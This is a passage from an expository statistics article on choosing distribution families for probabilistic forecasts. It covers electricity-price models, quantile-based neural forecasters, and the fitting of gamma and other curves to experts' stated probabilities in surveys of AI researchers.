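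| Sinh-arcsinh, constant shape | 19.34 | 1.24 | 3.86 | 4.01 | 1.42 |
| Johnson's SU, constant shape | 21.89 | 3.53 | 5.95 | 3.85 | 1.38 |
| Johnson's SU, changing skewness | 19.70 | 1.20 | 3.67 | 3.99 | 1.63 |
| Johnson's SU, all parameters changing | 19.39 | 1.13 | 3.53 | 3.41 | 1.29 |

Johnson's SU and the normal have almost the same absolute error and loss at the 95% quantile. But Johnson's SU reduces the loss by 17% at the 99% quantile and by 40% at the 1% quantile. Prices over the five years ranged from −2 to 700 euros. A symmetric distribution wide enough to cover the highest prices gives too much probability to prices far below zero, which may be why the normal did even worse than the naive model at the 1% quantile.

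Johnson's SU with a constant shape seems to have failed badly, but a single forecast probably caused this. The model's average absolute error is 2.45 above the normal's, and its standard error is 2.43, compared with 0.12 for the normal. One huge error of size $X$ among $n$ forecasts raises the average error by $X/n$ and by itself gives that average a standard error of about $X/n$. One price forecast about 64,000 euros too high would therefore produce both the 2.45 and the 2.43. It would also add about 2.3 or 2.4 to the average losses at the 1% and 5% quantiles but only 0.12 at the 95% quantile. These amounts closely match the standard errors that Ciarreta and colleagues report for those losses.

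Spanish prices could not exceed 4,000 euros in those years, so a simple check against the market's limits would have caught such a forecast. Without that forecast, the model's losses would be about 1.2 at the 1% quantile, 3.7 at the 5% quantile and 1.4 at the 99% quantile. Most of the gain over the normal distribution at these quantiles would then come from using Johnson's SU, and only a small part from letting its shape change with the predictors.

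### How significance tests affect the verdict

Lerch, Marcjasz and colleagues, and Ciarreta and colleagues all used the Diebold-Mariano test to decide whether one forecast was better than another. It takes the difference $d_t$ between the two scores for each forecast and divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. This simple form assumes that they are independent. Values beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level.

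The Spanish results show how the test can mislead. The sinh-arcsinh's advantage of 0.10 in absolute error over the normal was significant, with a p-value of 0.017. The much larger gap of 2.50 between the constant-parameter and changing-parameter versions of Johnson's SU was not, with a p-value of 0.30. If one absurd forecast creates the whole gap, the average difference is nearly equal to its standard error, so the p-value is about 0.3 however large the error was. A forecaster should look at the largest individual errors before relying on either the average or the test.

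Correlated errors cause the opposite problem by making small differences look more certain than they are. Ciarreta and colleagues pooled the 24 hours without correcting for autocorrelation, but unexpected weather or demand usually affects many hours of the same day. If all 24 differences were perfectly correlated, the true standard error would be nearly five times the calculated one, and the advantage of 0.10 would no longer be significant.

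The amount of data also affects whether a difference is significant. In Lerch's American data, the GEV's 1.3% gain in CRPS over the truncated normal was significant. With only 3,150 Hungarian forecasts, most differences were not significant, although the GEV's gain for high winds was about as large there as in the other two regions. A non-significant result from a short test is therefore poor evidence that the choice of family doesn't matter.

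The test also treats trained neural networks as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training. Marcjasz and colleagues found that their averaged Johnson's SU forecast was significantly better than all the others. To find out whether this advantage comes from the distribution family, a forecaster would have to repeat the tuning and averaging several times for each family and compare the gap between families with the variation between repetitions.

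## Quantiles, samples and neural networks in place of a named family

The wind, rainfall and electricity forecasters chose from a short list of named families. Other methods estimate quantiles or draw samples without a formula for the whole distribution. They avoid some of the error from a wrong family, but they rely on assumptions of their own and need far more data to forecast the tails.

### A separate line for each quantile

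*Quantile regression*, which the growth-at-risk studies used, fits a separate line for each quantile level $\tau$:

$$q_\tau(x) = \beta_{\tau 0} + \beta_{\tau 1}x_1 + \dots + \beta_{\tau p}x_p .$$

The forecaster chooses the coefficients that minimise the total pinball loss on past data. As in the shop's stocking decision, the expected loss is lowest at the value where the true cumulative probability equals $\tau$, whatever the shape of the distribution.

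The method assumes that each quantile is a linear function of the predictors. Lines with different slopes cross somewhere, so for some predictor values the forecast 90% quantile lies above the 95% quantile. Forecasters often fix this by sorting the quantiles.

The bigger problem is the amount of data it takes. Without predictors, the estimate is just a quantile of the past observations, and its standard error in large samples is

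$$\frac{1}{g(q_\tau)}\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}} ,$$

where $g$ is the true density. The density is small in the tail, so the error is large. With 1,000 weeks of the shop's heavy-tailed demand, the 99% stock level has a standard error of about 6 units, as large as the permanent error from assuming a normal distribution. If demand really is normal, the raw 99% quantile needs almost four times as many observations as a fitted normal for the same precision. It takes 299 weeks to have a 95% chance that even one observation lies above the true 99% quantile.

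### Isotonic distributional regression

*Isotonic distributional regression* turns point forecasts into distributions. It assumes that, for every threshold $z$, the probability of an outcome at or below $z$ does not rise as the point forecast rises.

Suppose the shop forecast sales of 80, 90, 100 and 110 units in four past weeks and then sold 85, 105, 95 and 120. For a threshold of 100, the algorithm gives each week a 1 if sales were at most 100 and a 0 otherwise, producing 1, 0, 1, 0. The assumption rules out the rise from the second week to the third, so the algorithm averages those two weeks and gets 1, ½, ½, 0 as the forecast probabilities of selling at most 100 units. Repeating the calculation for every threshold gives the whole distribution. For example, a forecast of 90 or 100 units gives sales of 95 and 105 a probability of ½ each.

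The method interpolates for a new forecast between two old ones. For example, a forecast of 105 gives probability ¼ to 95, ¼ to 105 and ½ to 120. Among all distributions that satisfy the assumption, the result has the best CRPS on the past data, and the forecaster has nothing to tune.

The assumption can fail when the spread changes. If promotions raise the shop's mean demand from 100 to 110 units and its standard deviation from 20 to 40, the 5% quantile of normally distributed demand falls from 67 to 44, although the point forecast rises. Isotonic regression cannot represent a quantile that falls as the point forecast rises. It also cannot forecast any outcome above the highest in its data. And since it estimates each distribution mostly from weeks with similar forecasts, it needs hundreds of weeks with forecasts near the current one to produce a usable 99% quantile.

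### Intervals from past errors

*Conformal prediction* builds limits from the errors of any existing forecast. To get an upper limit at level $\tau$, the shop sorts its $n$ past errors (sales minus forecast), takes the one with rank $\tau(n+1)$, rounded up, and adds it to the new forecast. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the next error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. The outcome is then at or below the limit with probability at least $\tau$, whatever the error distribution and however bad the forecast.

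The rank cannot exceed $n$, so a 95% limit needs at least 19 past errors, a 99% limit needs 99 and a 99.9% limit needs 999. With ten weeks of data, the highest level the shop can guarantee is 91%. Even with 99 errors, the 99% limit is rough because the largest error alone sets it. The guarantee is an average over all the records the shop might have had, and one in twenty records of 99 errors would give a limit that covers less than 97% of future weeks.

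The guarantee also holds only on average across different kinds of weeks. Suppose the forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20 units in ordinary weeks and 30 in promotion weeks, which make up 40% of all weeks. The conformal 95% upper limit is the forecast plus 40 units in every week. It covers 97.7% of ordinary weeks but only 90.9% of promotion weeks.

Many forecasters use absolute errors instead of signed ones, which gives an interval centred on the point forecast. Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024), in *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, point out that reading quantiles from such an interval requires symmetric errors. For the shop's gamma demand, the interval centred on the mean that covers 90% of weeks runs from 25 to 175 units. Demand exceeds 175 in about 8% of weeks, so a shop that used 175 as its 95%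 stock level would run out more often than the intended 5%.

### Networks that produce samples

A generative network transforms random noise and the predictors into a possible outcome. Repeating this with new noise gives a sample from the predictive distribution. The network learns the transformation from data, whereas Johnson's SU uses a fixed formula that stretches a normal variable with a hyperbolic sine.

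Training a network that outputs samples is harder than fitting a named family, because samples have no density to put into the log score. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Prior Mapping Framework for Non-stationary Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, estimate the density by placing a narrow normal curve on each sample and averaging the curves. Narrower curves blur the distribution less but make the estimate noisier. They also add the squared error of the sample mean to the loss, because training stalls when all the samples lie far from the outcome and the estimated density there is nearly zero.

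According to one paper, generative models need a lot of data and computing to learn complicated patterns from plain noise. The paper's network therefore still starts from a parametric family, a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on recent data, and transforms draws from it.

The choice of noise can also limit how heavy the forecast's tails can be. Many networks, including this one, have layers that become nearly linear for large inputs. These networks can stretch extreme noise values only by a constant factor, so if the noise is normal, the far tail of the output is no heavier than that of some normal distribution.

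The accuracy of a sampled quantile depends on both the number of draws from the network and the number of real observations used to train it. The forecaster can draw as many samples as the computer allows. With normal demand, 10,000 draws locate the network's own 99% quantile to within about 0.75 units, compared with 7.5 units for 100 draws. But extra draws do not add to the real observations from which the network learned its tail.

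### A test on electricity prices, 2019 to 2023

Lipiecki and colleagues compared most of these methods with the Johnson's SU network of Marcjasz and colleagues on hourly prices in Germany and Spain. They turned the point forecasts of a linear regression with about 250 predictors into distributions in four ways: normal errors, quantile regression, conformal prediction based on absolute errors, and isotonic regression. A fifth forecast averaged the last three distributions. The table gives the average pinball loss for Germany over 99 percentiles; lower values are better. The first period runs from June 2019 to December 2020.

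| Forecast | 2019–20 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 1.408 | 4.370 | 10.878 | 4.641 |
| Quantile regression | 1.350 | 4.189 | 10.651 | 4.422 |
| Conformal prediction | 1.369 | 4.399 | 10.864 | 4.582 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.422 | 4.389 | 10.926 | 4.336 |
| Average of the last three | 1.310 | 3.970 | 10.199 | 4.215 |
| Johnson's SU network | 1.342 | 5.395 | 13.375 | 5.265 |

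Isotonic regression beat the network in seven of the eight combinations of country and period. The network's named output distribution was probably not the reason, because the regression with normal errors, which also uses a named family, beat the network in five of the eight. Lipiecki and colleagues used network settings that Marcjasz and colleagues had tuned on German data from 2015 to 2018, and the network did badly once prices soared in 2021. Lipiecki and colleagues did not retune it because a single round of tuning takes weeks, while isotonic regression takes less than half a minute for the whole test.

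The regression-based rows are a fairer comparison of distributions because they start from the same point forecasts. Quantile regression improved on normal errors by 0.3–4.7% across both countries. Isotonic regression ranged from 1% worse to 8% better. The average of the three was 6–9% better, though part of that gain comes from combining forecasts, which often helps regardless of which forecasts are combined.

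Isotonic regression did worse in the tails. On the ten lowest and ten highest percentiles, its loss in 2021 was 8% higher than that of normal errors in Germany and 14% higher in Spain. Its data covered at most the previous 182 days, and it cannot forecast a price above the highest in that window, which is a serious problem when prices are rising. The short windows also limited quantile regression. In a window of 28 days, the 97%, 98% and 99% lines must all lie on or above every observed price, so minimising the loss gives the same line for all three.

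Lipiecki and colleagues also could not reproduce the network's published score for the first German period. They got 1.342 instead of 1.304 and traced most of the difference to changes in the public data on expected demand and renewable generation. The difference of 0.038 is almost as large as the 0.049 gap between the normal and Johnson's SU networks in the original study.

### How neural forecasters moved from families to quantiles

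DeepAR, a neural network that Amazon researchers introduced in 2017, learned from many related time series at once. For each future step, it returned the parameters of a distribution family that the user chose beforehand, usually a normal distribution for continuous data and a negative binomial for counts.

Later developers wanted one model that could forecast almost any series without retraining, and a single family was too narrow for that. Salesforce's first Moirai models, including *Moirai-MoE* (2024), returned the parameters of a mixture of distributions. Datadog built a similar model, Toto, for measurements of computer systems, which often contain extreme outliers. In *This Time is Different*, Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) found that mixtures of normals made training unstable on such data, so they used mixtures of Student's t distributions. They still had to add a second loss to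 keep the fit from degenerating.

Both companies have since abandoned mixtures. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) write in *Moirai 2.0* that the mixture had worked less well in practice and complicated the model. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) report in *Toto 2.0* that the Student's t mixture became numerically unstable in larger models and could diverge when predictions approached zero. Both models now return nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and are trained with the pinball loss. The slope of this loss depends only on whether the outcome was above or below the forecast, so a large outlier affects training no more than a small miss in the same direction.

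Google's TimesFM originally produced point forecasts and, according to *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), experimental quantiles. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) describes the output of the current version, TimesFM-3.

| Model | Earlier output | Current output | Highest quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 2.0 | Mixture of distributions | 9 quantiles | 90% |
| Toto 2.0 | Mixture of Student's t distributions | 9 quantiles | 90% |
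| TimesFM-3 | Point forecast | 9 quantiles | 90% |
| Chronos-2 | Samples | 21 quantiles | 99% |

Amazon's original Chronos drew samples of whole future paths. *Foundation Model Forecasts* notes that Chronos's developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts after they switched to quantiles. But separate quantiles for each week omit how demand in one week is related to demand in the next, which sampled paths include. Suppose the shop has to wait two weeks for a delivery, and demand in each week is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. To cover total demand with 99% probability, the shop needs 266 units if the weeks are independent and 293 if they are perfectly correlated. The weekly quantiles are the same in both cases, and so are distributions from a named family fitted to each week separately.

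### Tests that change only the output

The developers chose quantiles as much for stable training as for accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on accuracy. It kept several pretrained networks fixed and trained new output layers for them that predicted a normal, a Student's t, a mixture of four families, or a set of quantiles. The quantiles, the Student's t and the mixture, but not the normal, had very similar calibration errors on all the data sets. So a single parameter for tail weight seems to have been enough to match the calibration of the quantiles.

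Liu and colleagues found a larger effect. They changed their model one step at a time, and in one step they replaced only the mixture and its likelihood, using quantiles and the pinball loss instead. The CRPS, measured relative to a naive forecast, fell from 0.580 to 0.553, and the scaled absolute error fell from 0.850 to 0.744. In their abstract, they attribute most of the overall gain to other design changes, but in the step-by-step results the switch to quantiles reduced the absolute error more than any other step.

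But this step changed the training score as well as the output. At the median, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and its average over nine quantiles approximates the CRPS (*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, 2026). The new model was therefore trained on almost the same measures used to test it. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) found that changing only the training score can change how pretrained models perform. Comparing the new model with a mixture trained on the CRPS would have been fairer.

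*Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) used four networks to forecast financial returns and compared three types of output: a point forecast with normal errors added afterwards, a normal distribution, and a mixture of normals. It concludes that the choice of output matters more than the choice of network. With one of the networks, varying the number of normals in the mixture from two to eight changed the CRPS by less than 0.0003. But the CRPS barely responds to errors in the far tail, so this does not show that two normals are enough to forecast extreme returns.

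A network can also return probabilities instead of quantiles. Hanus and Baruník (2025), in *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, set 31 price thresholds for each hour from past data and trained a network to forecast the probability that the price would stay below each one. A penalty discourages probabilities that fall as the threshold rises. They argue that assumed distributions can misrepresent skewed and heavy-tailed prices. They used the same German data as Lipiecki and colleagues, and their method was significantly better in some periods but did not beat every competitor throughout. Besher and colleagues likewise found no overall winner when they compared several kinds of probabilistic forecasts on common data sets.

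### Pretrained models and electricity prices, 2021 to 2025

In *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (September 2026), Lipiecki and Weron compared nine pretrained models with a Johnson's SU network for Germany, Poland and Spain, this time retuning the network every year. The best pretrained models came from the TabPFN family, trained entirely on synthetic tables. Given past prices and predictors, they return a histogram for the new price without retraining. The table gives results for some of the models in euros per megawatt-hour. The CRPS values are on about twice the scale of the pinball losses above.

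| Model | Output | Absolute error, Germany | CRPS, Germany | CRPS, Poland | CRPS, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Histogram | 12.59 | 9.15 | 9.61 | 8.15 |
| Johnson's SU network | Four parameters | 14.58 | 10.70 | 10.96 | 9.30 |
| Chronos-2 | 21 quantiles | 16.13 | 11.80 | 10.74 | 9.46 |
| Linear regression | Conformal limits | 15.93 | 12.23 | 11.44 | 10.06 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 9 quantiles | 18.79 | 14.26 | 12.75 | 10.54 |
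| Moirai 2.0 | 9 quantiles | 21.84 | 16.20 | 13.37 | 11.33 |

TabPFN-3 improved on the network's CRPS by 12–15%. Its absolute error, which depends only on the median forecast, was lower by nearly as much. If two forecasts had the same shape and one had smaller errors, both measures would fall by the same percentage, so a better shape can explain only about 1% of the improvement in CRPS. TabPFN-3 did better mainly because its median forecasts were more accurate.

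The poor results of Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 are not evidence against quantiles either. Moirai 2.0 cannot use predictors, so it had no forecasts of demand, wind or sunshine, and TimesFM-2.5 could use them only through an added linear regression. The Johnson's SU network beat the linear regression with conformal limits in all three markets, although it had lost to a similar regression in most of the earlier test. This supports the view that outdated settings caused the network's earlier failure.

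Lipiecki and Weron also simulated a battery owner who buys power in a cheap hour and sells it in an expensive one, with price limits taken from the forecast quantiles. With cautious limits at the 25% and 75% quantiles, the owner earned the most in all three markets by using the Johnson's SU network. In Germany, the owner earned 86,123 euros over five years with that network, compared with 80,768 with TabPFN-3. With bolder limits at the 5% and 95% quantiles, the owner earned the most with a version of TabPFN for time series. Profit is not a proper score, so these results do not show which forecast was closer to the truth, but they are a reason not to choose a model for a particular decision by its CRPS alone.

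The simulation also showed a shortcoming of the nine-quantile outputs. With TimesFM-2.5's forecasts, setting limits at the 5% and 95% quantiles earned exactly the same profit as setting them at the 10% and 90% quantiles, probably because the model outputs no quantiles beyond 10% and 90%, so both strategies used the same numbers.

### One family for every series, or no tail at all

*Foundation Model Forecasts* argues that a single family is hard to justify in a model meant to forecast arbitrary series. A shop owner knows that sales are non-negative counts, but the developers of a pretrained model do not know whether a user will bring sales, electricity prices or river levels, and no single family suits all three. This argument is strong against a fixed normal distribution but weaker against mixtures and families with shape parameters, because the network can then output a different shape for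 each series. *Beyond Accuracy* found that such outputs can be as well calibrated as quantiles.

The same paper grants that parametric outputs have advantages in the tails. They give every quantile, and often a closed formula for the probability of an extreme event. For Johnson's SU, the probability that the outcome exceeds $y$ is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\gamma+\delta\,\sinh^{-1}\frac{y-\xi}{\lambda}\right).$$

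A distribution with $\gamma = 0$, $\delta = 1$, a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 gives the shop a 0.20% probability of selling more than 200 units. The true probability under the heavy-tailed demand is 0.16%. A nine-quantile forecast with a 90% quantile of 119 units implies only that this probability is at most 10%.

Extending the nine quantiles above the 90% level is risky. A normal distribution with the same median and 90% quantile (119 units) as the heavy-tailed demand differs from it by at most a little over one unit at the nine levels. But it puts the 99% stock level at 134 units instead of 152, and the 99.9% level at 146 instead of 218. Training on more data would not correct the extension, because the pinball loss at these nine levels does not depend on the distribution's shape above the 90% quantile.

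*Foundation Model Forecasts* recommends retraining a model to predict extreme quantiles rather than extrapolating from moderate ones. Chronos-2 already predicts the 1% and 99% quantiles. Estimating such quantiles requires many observations, which pretraining on many series supplies, but a user with a short record can hardly check whether the estimates suit a new series.

A compromise is to keep the quantiles in the centre and attach a parametric tail. A common choice is the generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale $\beta$ and the same shape parameter $\xi$ as the generalised extreme value distribution. Above the 90% quantile $u$, it gives

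$$q_\tau = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{0.1}{1-\tau}\right)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

The 99.9% quantile lies $4.6\beta$ above $u$ if $\xi$ is zero and $10.9\beta$ above $u$ if $\xi$ is one third, the value for a Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The nine quantiles contain almost no information about $\xi$, so the forecaster has to estimate it from the largest past errors or from similar series.

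## Fitting distributions to experts' stated probabilities

Sometimes the only data are two or three probabilities that an expert states, and the analyst supplies the rest of the curve. Statisticians call this *elicitation* and use it where records are scarce, for example in nuclear safety and in planning clinical trials.

Suppose an expert gives an event a 10% chance of happening within 10 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 150 years. These answers are three points on a cumulative distribution. A family with two parameters can usually match two of them, but in general not all three. The common practice, according to Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, is to choose the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the squared error

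$$\sum_{i}\big(p_i - F_\theta(x_i)\big)^2 ,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability that the event happens by time $x_i$.

The usual argument for a small family is weaker here, because three answers are not a random sample and the $k/(2n)$ rule does not apply to them. Even so, *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, found that researchers often seemed to keep poorly fitting distributions because they were mathematically convenient. Only one of the publications it covered reported comparing several families. Some experts felt they had to give symmetric answers because their statistical training had used the normal distribution so much.

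### Gamma curves in a survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which 2,778 researchers estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Half of them named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave probabilities for three fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers by least squares, then averaged the fitted probabilities for each year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first round, used the same method.

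*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers. The median gamma fit was acceptable, but some fits were very poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. The respondent's odds were 9 to 1 and the curve's were about 7,000 to 1, an odds ratio of 777. In roughly the worst 15% of fits, at least one answer was off by a very large odds ratio.

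Adamczewski noticed that the bad fits matched two answers well and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. This happens because the fitting minimizes squared error. If the stated probability is 90%, the fitted one can exceed it by at most 0.1, so the squared error of a curve that is too high there is at most 0.01. The same limit applies to a curve that is too low at the 10% answer. At the 50% answer, the squared error can reach 0.25. When no gamma distribution can match all three points, the one with the smallest total squared error therefore often misses an outer point.

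Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

$$-\sum_i\big[p_i\log F_\theta(x_i) + (1-p_i)\log(1-F_\theta(x_i))\big].$$

Apart from a constant, each term is the log score the respondent would expect to lose by using the fitted probability to forecast whether the event happens by $x_i$. The loss grows without limit as the fitted probability approaches 0 or 1. Fitting 99.98% to a stated 90% is about as bad as fitting 60% to a stated 50% under squared error, but as bad as fitting 90% to a stated 50% under the log loss.

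The table shows the best gamma for the expert in the opening example under each loss.

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Gamma, squared error | 10% | 50% | 99.99999996% |
| Gamma, log loss | 21% | 35% | 92% |

The expert gave a one-in-ten chance that the event would take more than 150 years. The squared-error fit reduces that chance to less than one in two billion. Fitting with log loss avoids this, but it doubles the 10% answer and lowers the 50% answer to 35%. It spreads the error over the three points but can't remove it, because the gamma distribution has too few parameters to match all three.

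### Why the aggregate barely moved

Adamczewski also replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three answers. Adamczewski developed these proprietary interpolation methods and sells access to them, but the curves fitted to the survey are public. Switching to these curves, to the log loss, or to other families such as the Weibull and the generalised gamma made very little difference to the aggregate forecast. Adamczewski admits not fully understanding why the effect was so small, but suggests that most of the gamma fits were good enough.

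The researchers' median answers support this explanation. When asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma distribution with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those times.

Averaging probabilities also limits the effect of the bad fits. Going from 90% to 99.98% multiplies the odds by 777 but adds only about ten percentage points. If 15 of 100 respondents had errors of this size in the same direction for the same year, the mean would shift by 1.5 points. Squared error is therefore more reasonable for this aggregate than for describing one person's beliefs.

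Some other aggregates would be more sensitive, such as the geometric mean of odds, which gives much more weight to extreme forecasts. If one forecast is 10% and the other falls from 1% to 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds lowers the combined forecast from 3.2% to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. With the geometric mean, the same 15 errors would multiply the combined odds by 2.7. Adamczewski could not use it on the survey, because many fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in nearly every year, and a single such curve can determine the result. Some respondents had also stated 0% or 100%.

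The choice between the mean and the median had a much larger effect than the choice of distribution family. The mean and median already differ in the raw answers, which the table gives for respondents who stated probabilities for fixed horizons.

| Milestone in the 2023 survey | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| All tasks, within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
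| All occupations, within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| All occupations, within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

For the automation of all occupations, most respondents gave very low probabilities for the next few decades, and a minority who gave high ones pulled up the mean. In the fitted curves, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and 100%. The median starts below the mean and later rises above it, so it gives a more concentrated forecast. Adamczewski prefers the median, partly because it gives the same curve whether one aggregates probabilities or years, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

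Averaging the years themselves does not work. Grace and colleagues coded answers such as "never" as 100 million years, which pushed the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations to about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, instead took the median of the fitted gamma parameters, a method it describes as less sensitive to outliers. This gave a steeper curve than averaging the probabilities.

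Adamczewski's preferred curve reaches 50% in 2073, while the published curve for all tasks reached it in 2047. Little can be inferred about the gamma from this difference, because the new curve also combines the answers on tasks with the much later ones on occupations. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal in the original analysis. Respondents who stated probabilities for fixed horizons put the 50% point for all tasks 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those who named years. All these dates are from 2023 and only illustrate the fitting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts' more recent forecasts had been too slow.

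### A survey that tried four families in turn

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024, asking when there would be an AI system that can perceive and feel from its own point of view. They had planned to fit gamma distributions but did not follow that plan, because a gamma distribution's two parameters typically could not match three answers.

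They tried more flexible families in a fixed order and kept the first whose quantiles were within one year of the experts' stated years. For the mixture, they instead required probabilities within one percentage point of the stated ones.

| Order | Family | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metalog with a lower bound of zero | 812 |
| 2 | Johnson quantile-parameterised distribution | 18 |
| 3 | Mixture of three skew-normals | 90 |
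| 4 | Shifted log-normal | 194 |
| – | No acceptable fit, excluded | 109 |

They tried the second family, whose parameters are three quantiles, only for respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities.

This procedure avoids errors like a fitted probability of 99.98% for a stated 90%. But two people's forecasts can have different tails because different families happened to pass the test. The mixture has eleven free parameters for three answers, so many mixtures fit equally well and the result can depend on where the search starts. Dropping 109 respondents, or 9%, could also bias the aggregate if people with unusual answers were harder to fit.

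None of the four families can represent a belief that the event may never happen, because their cumulative probabilities all rise to 100%. Dreksler and colleagues asked about this separately, and the median answer was 10% among the researchers and 25% among the public. For a respondent who answered 25%, the curve should level off at 75%. An analyst could allow for this by adding a point mass at "never", just as a forecast for a slow-selling product can include extra probability of zero sales.

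### What an exact fit leaves open

Adamczewski knew of no three-parameter family that can match any three points. The shifted log-logistic distribution can, if the analyst lets the formula decide where the distribution starts. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses it for experts' quantiles. Its quantile function is

$$Q(p) = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{r^{\gamma}-1}{\gamma}, \qquad r = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

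Here $r$ is the odds corresponding to the probability $p$, so it is 9 at the 90% answer and 1 at the 50% answer.

With answers at 10%, 50% and 90%, $\mu$ is the median and $\gamma$ follows from

$$9^{\gamma} = \frac{Q(0.9)-Q(0.5)}{Q(0.5)-Q(0.1)} .$$

For the typical answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, $9^\gamma = 2$, so $\gamma = 0.32$. The table compares this curve with two others that match the answers exactly and with the gamma distribution that nearly matches them.

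| Curve | Already happened | Within 30 years | 99% reached after | 99.9% reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma (nearly exact) | 0% | 69% | 96 years | 137 years |
| Shifted log-normal | 2.1% | 70% | 96 years | 150 years |
| Shifted log-logistic | 3.0% | 71% | 118 years | 255 years |
| Metalog for log years | 0% | 70% | 122 years | 297 years |

The curves nearly agree between the stated points but differ by a factor of two beyond them, and the answers give no reason to prefer one. Both shifted curves start ten years before the survey, so they give some probability to the event having already happened, which it had not. For the expert who answered 10, 20 and 150 years, they start 9.2 years after the survey, so they put all of the stated 10% probability for the first ten years into the last ten months of that period.

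The survey on subjective experience shows this problem in real answers. Respondents who stated probabilities for fixed dates gave one for 2024, the year of the survey. Those who named years for fixed probabilities gave none for probabilities below 10%, so the fitted family mostly determined the lower tail of their curves. The mean fitted probability for 2025 was 20% with fixed dates but only 4% with fixed probabilities. By 2050, which was well within the range of most people's answers, the means were 50% and 53%. The wording probably explains part of the gap for 2025, but the fitted tail could also explain some of it.

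An exact fit can also treat the answers as more precise than they are. *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022) cites Winkler's argument that an expert has no true density, only a distribution they are content with for the moment. Its method uses a penalty to keep the curve from following the stated quantiles too closely. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* considers an expert who gives five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, that match a standard normal. If each probability could be off by 0.025 and each value by 0.05, almost any symmetric curve with one peak would still fit the expert's answers.

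Asking about more extreme values helps only if the expert can answer. Pitcan points out that experts have no usable information about the plausibility of values they consider impossible. In Pitcan's model, experts report how plausible individual values are, and every report has some minimum error. For a normal distribution, the most informative values to ask about are only 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations from the centre, and they move closer to it as the minimum error grows.

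The analyst can instead show the expert what the fitted curve implies. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes a translator who estimated how long pages of a book would take to translate into Arabic. After seeing the fitted range for the fifth-quickest page in a hundred, the translator thought the times were too long and changed the answers. Respondents to the AI survey typed numbers into text fields and never saw their curves, so the one who answered 90% could not object to the fitted 99.98%. When there are thousands of respondents, an analyst can at least repeat the calculation with several families that match the answers, and report a tail probability only if it is roughly the same across them.
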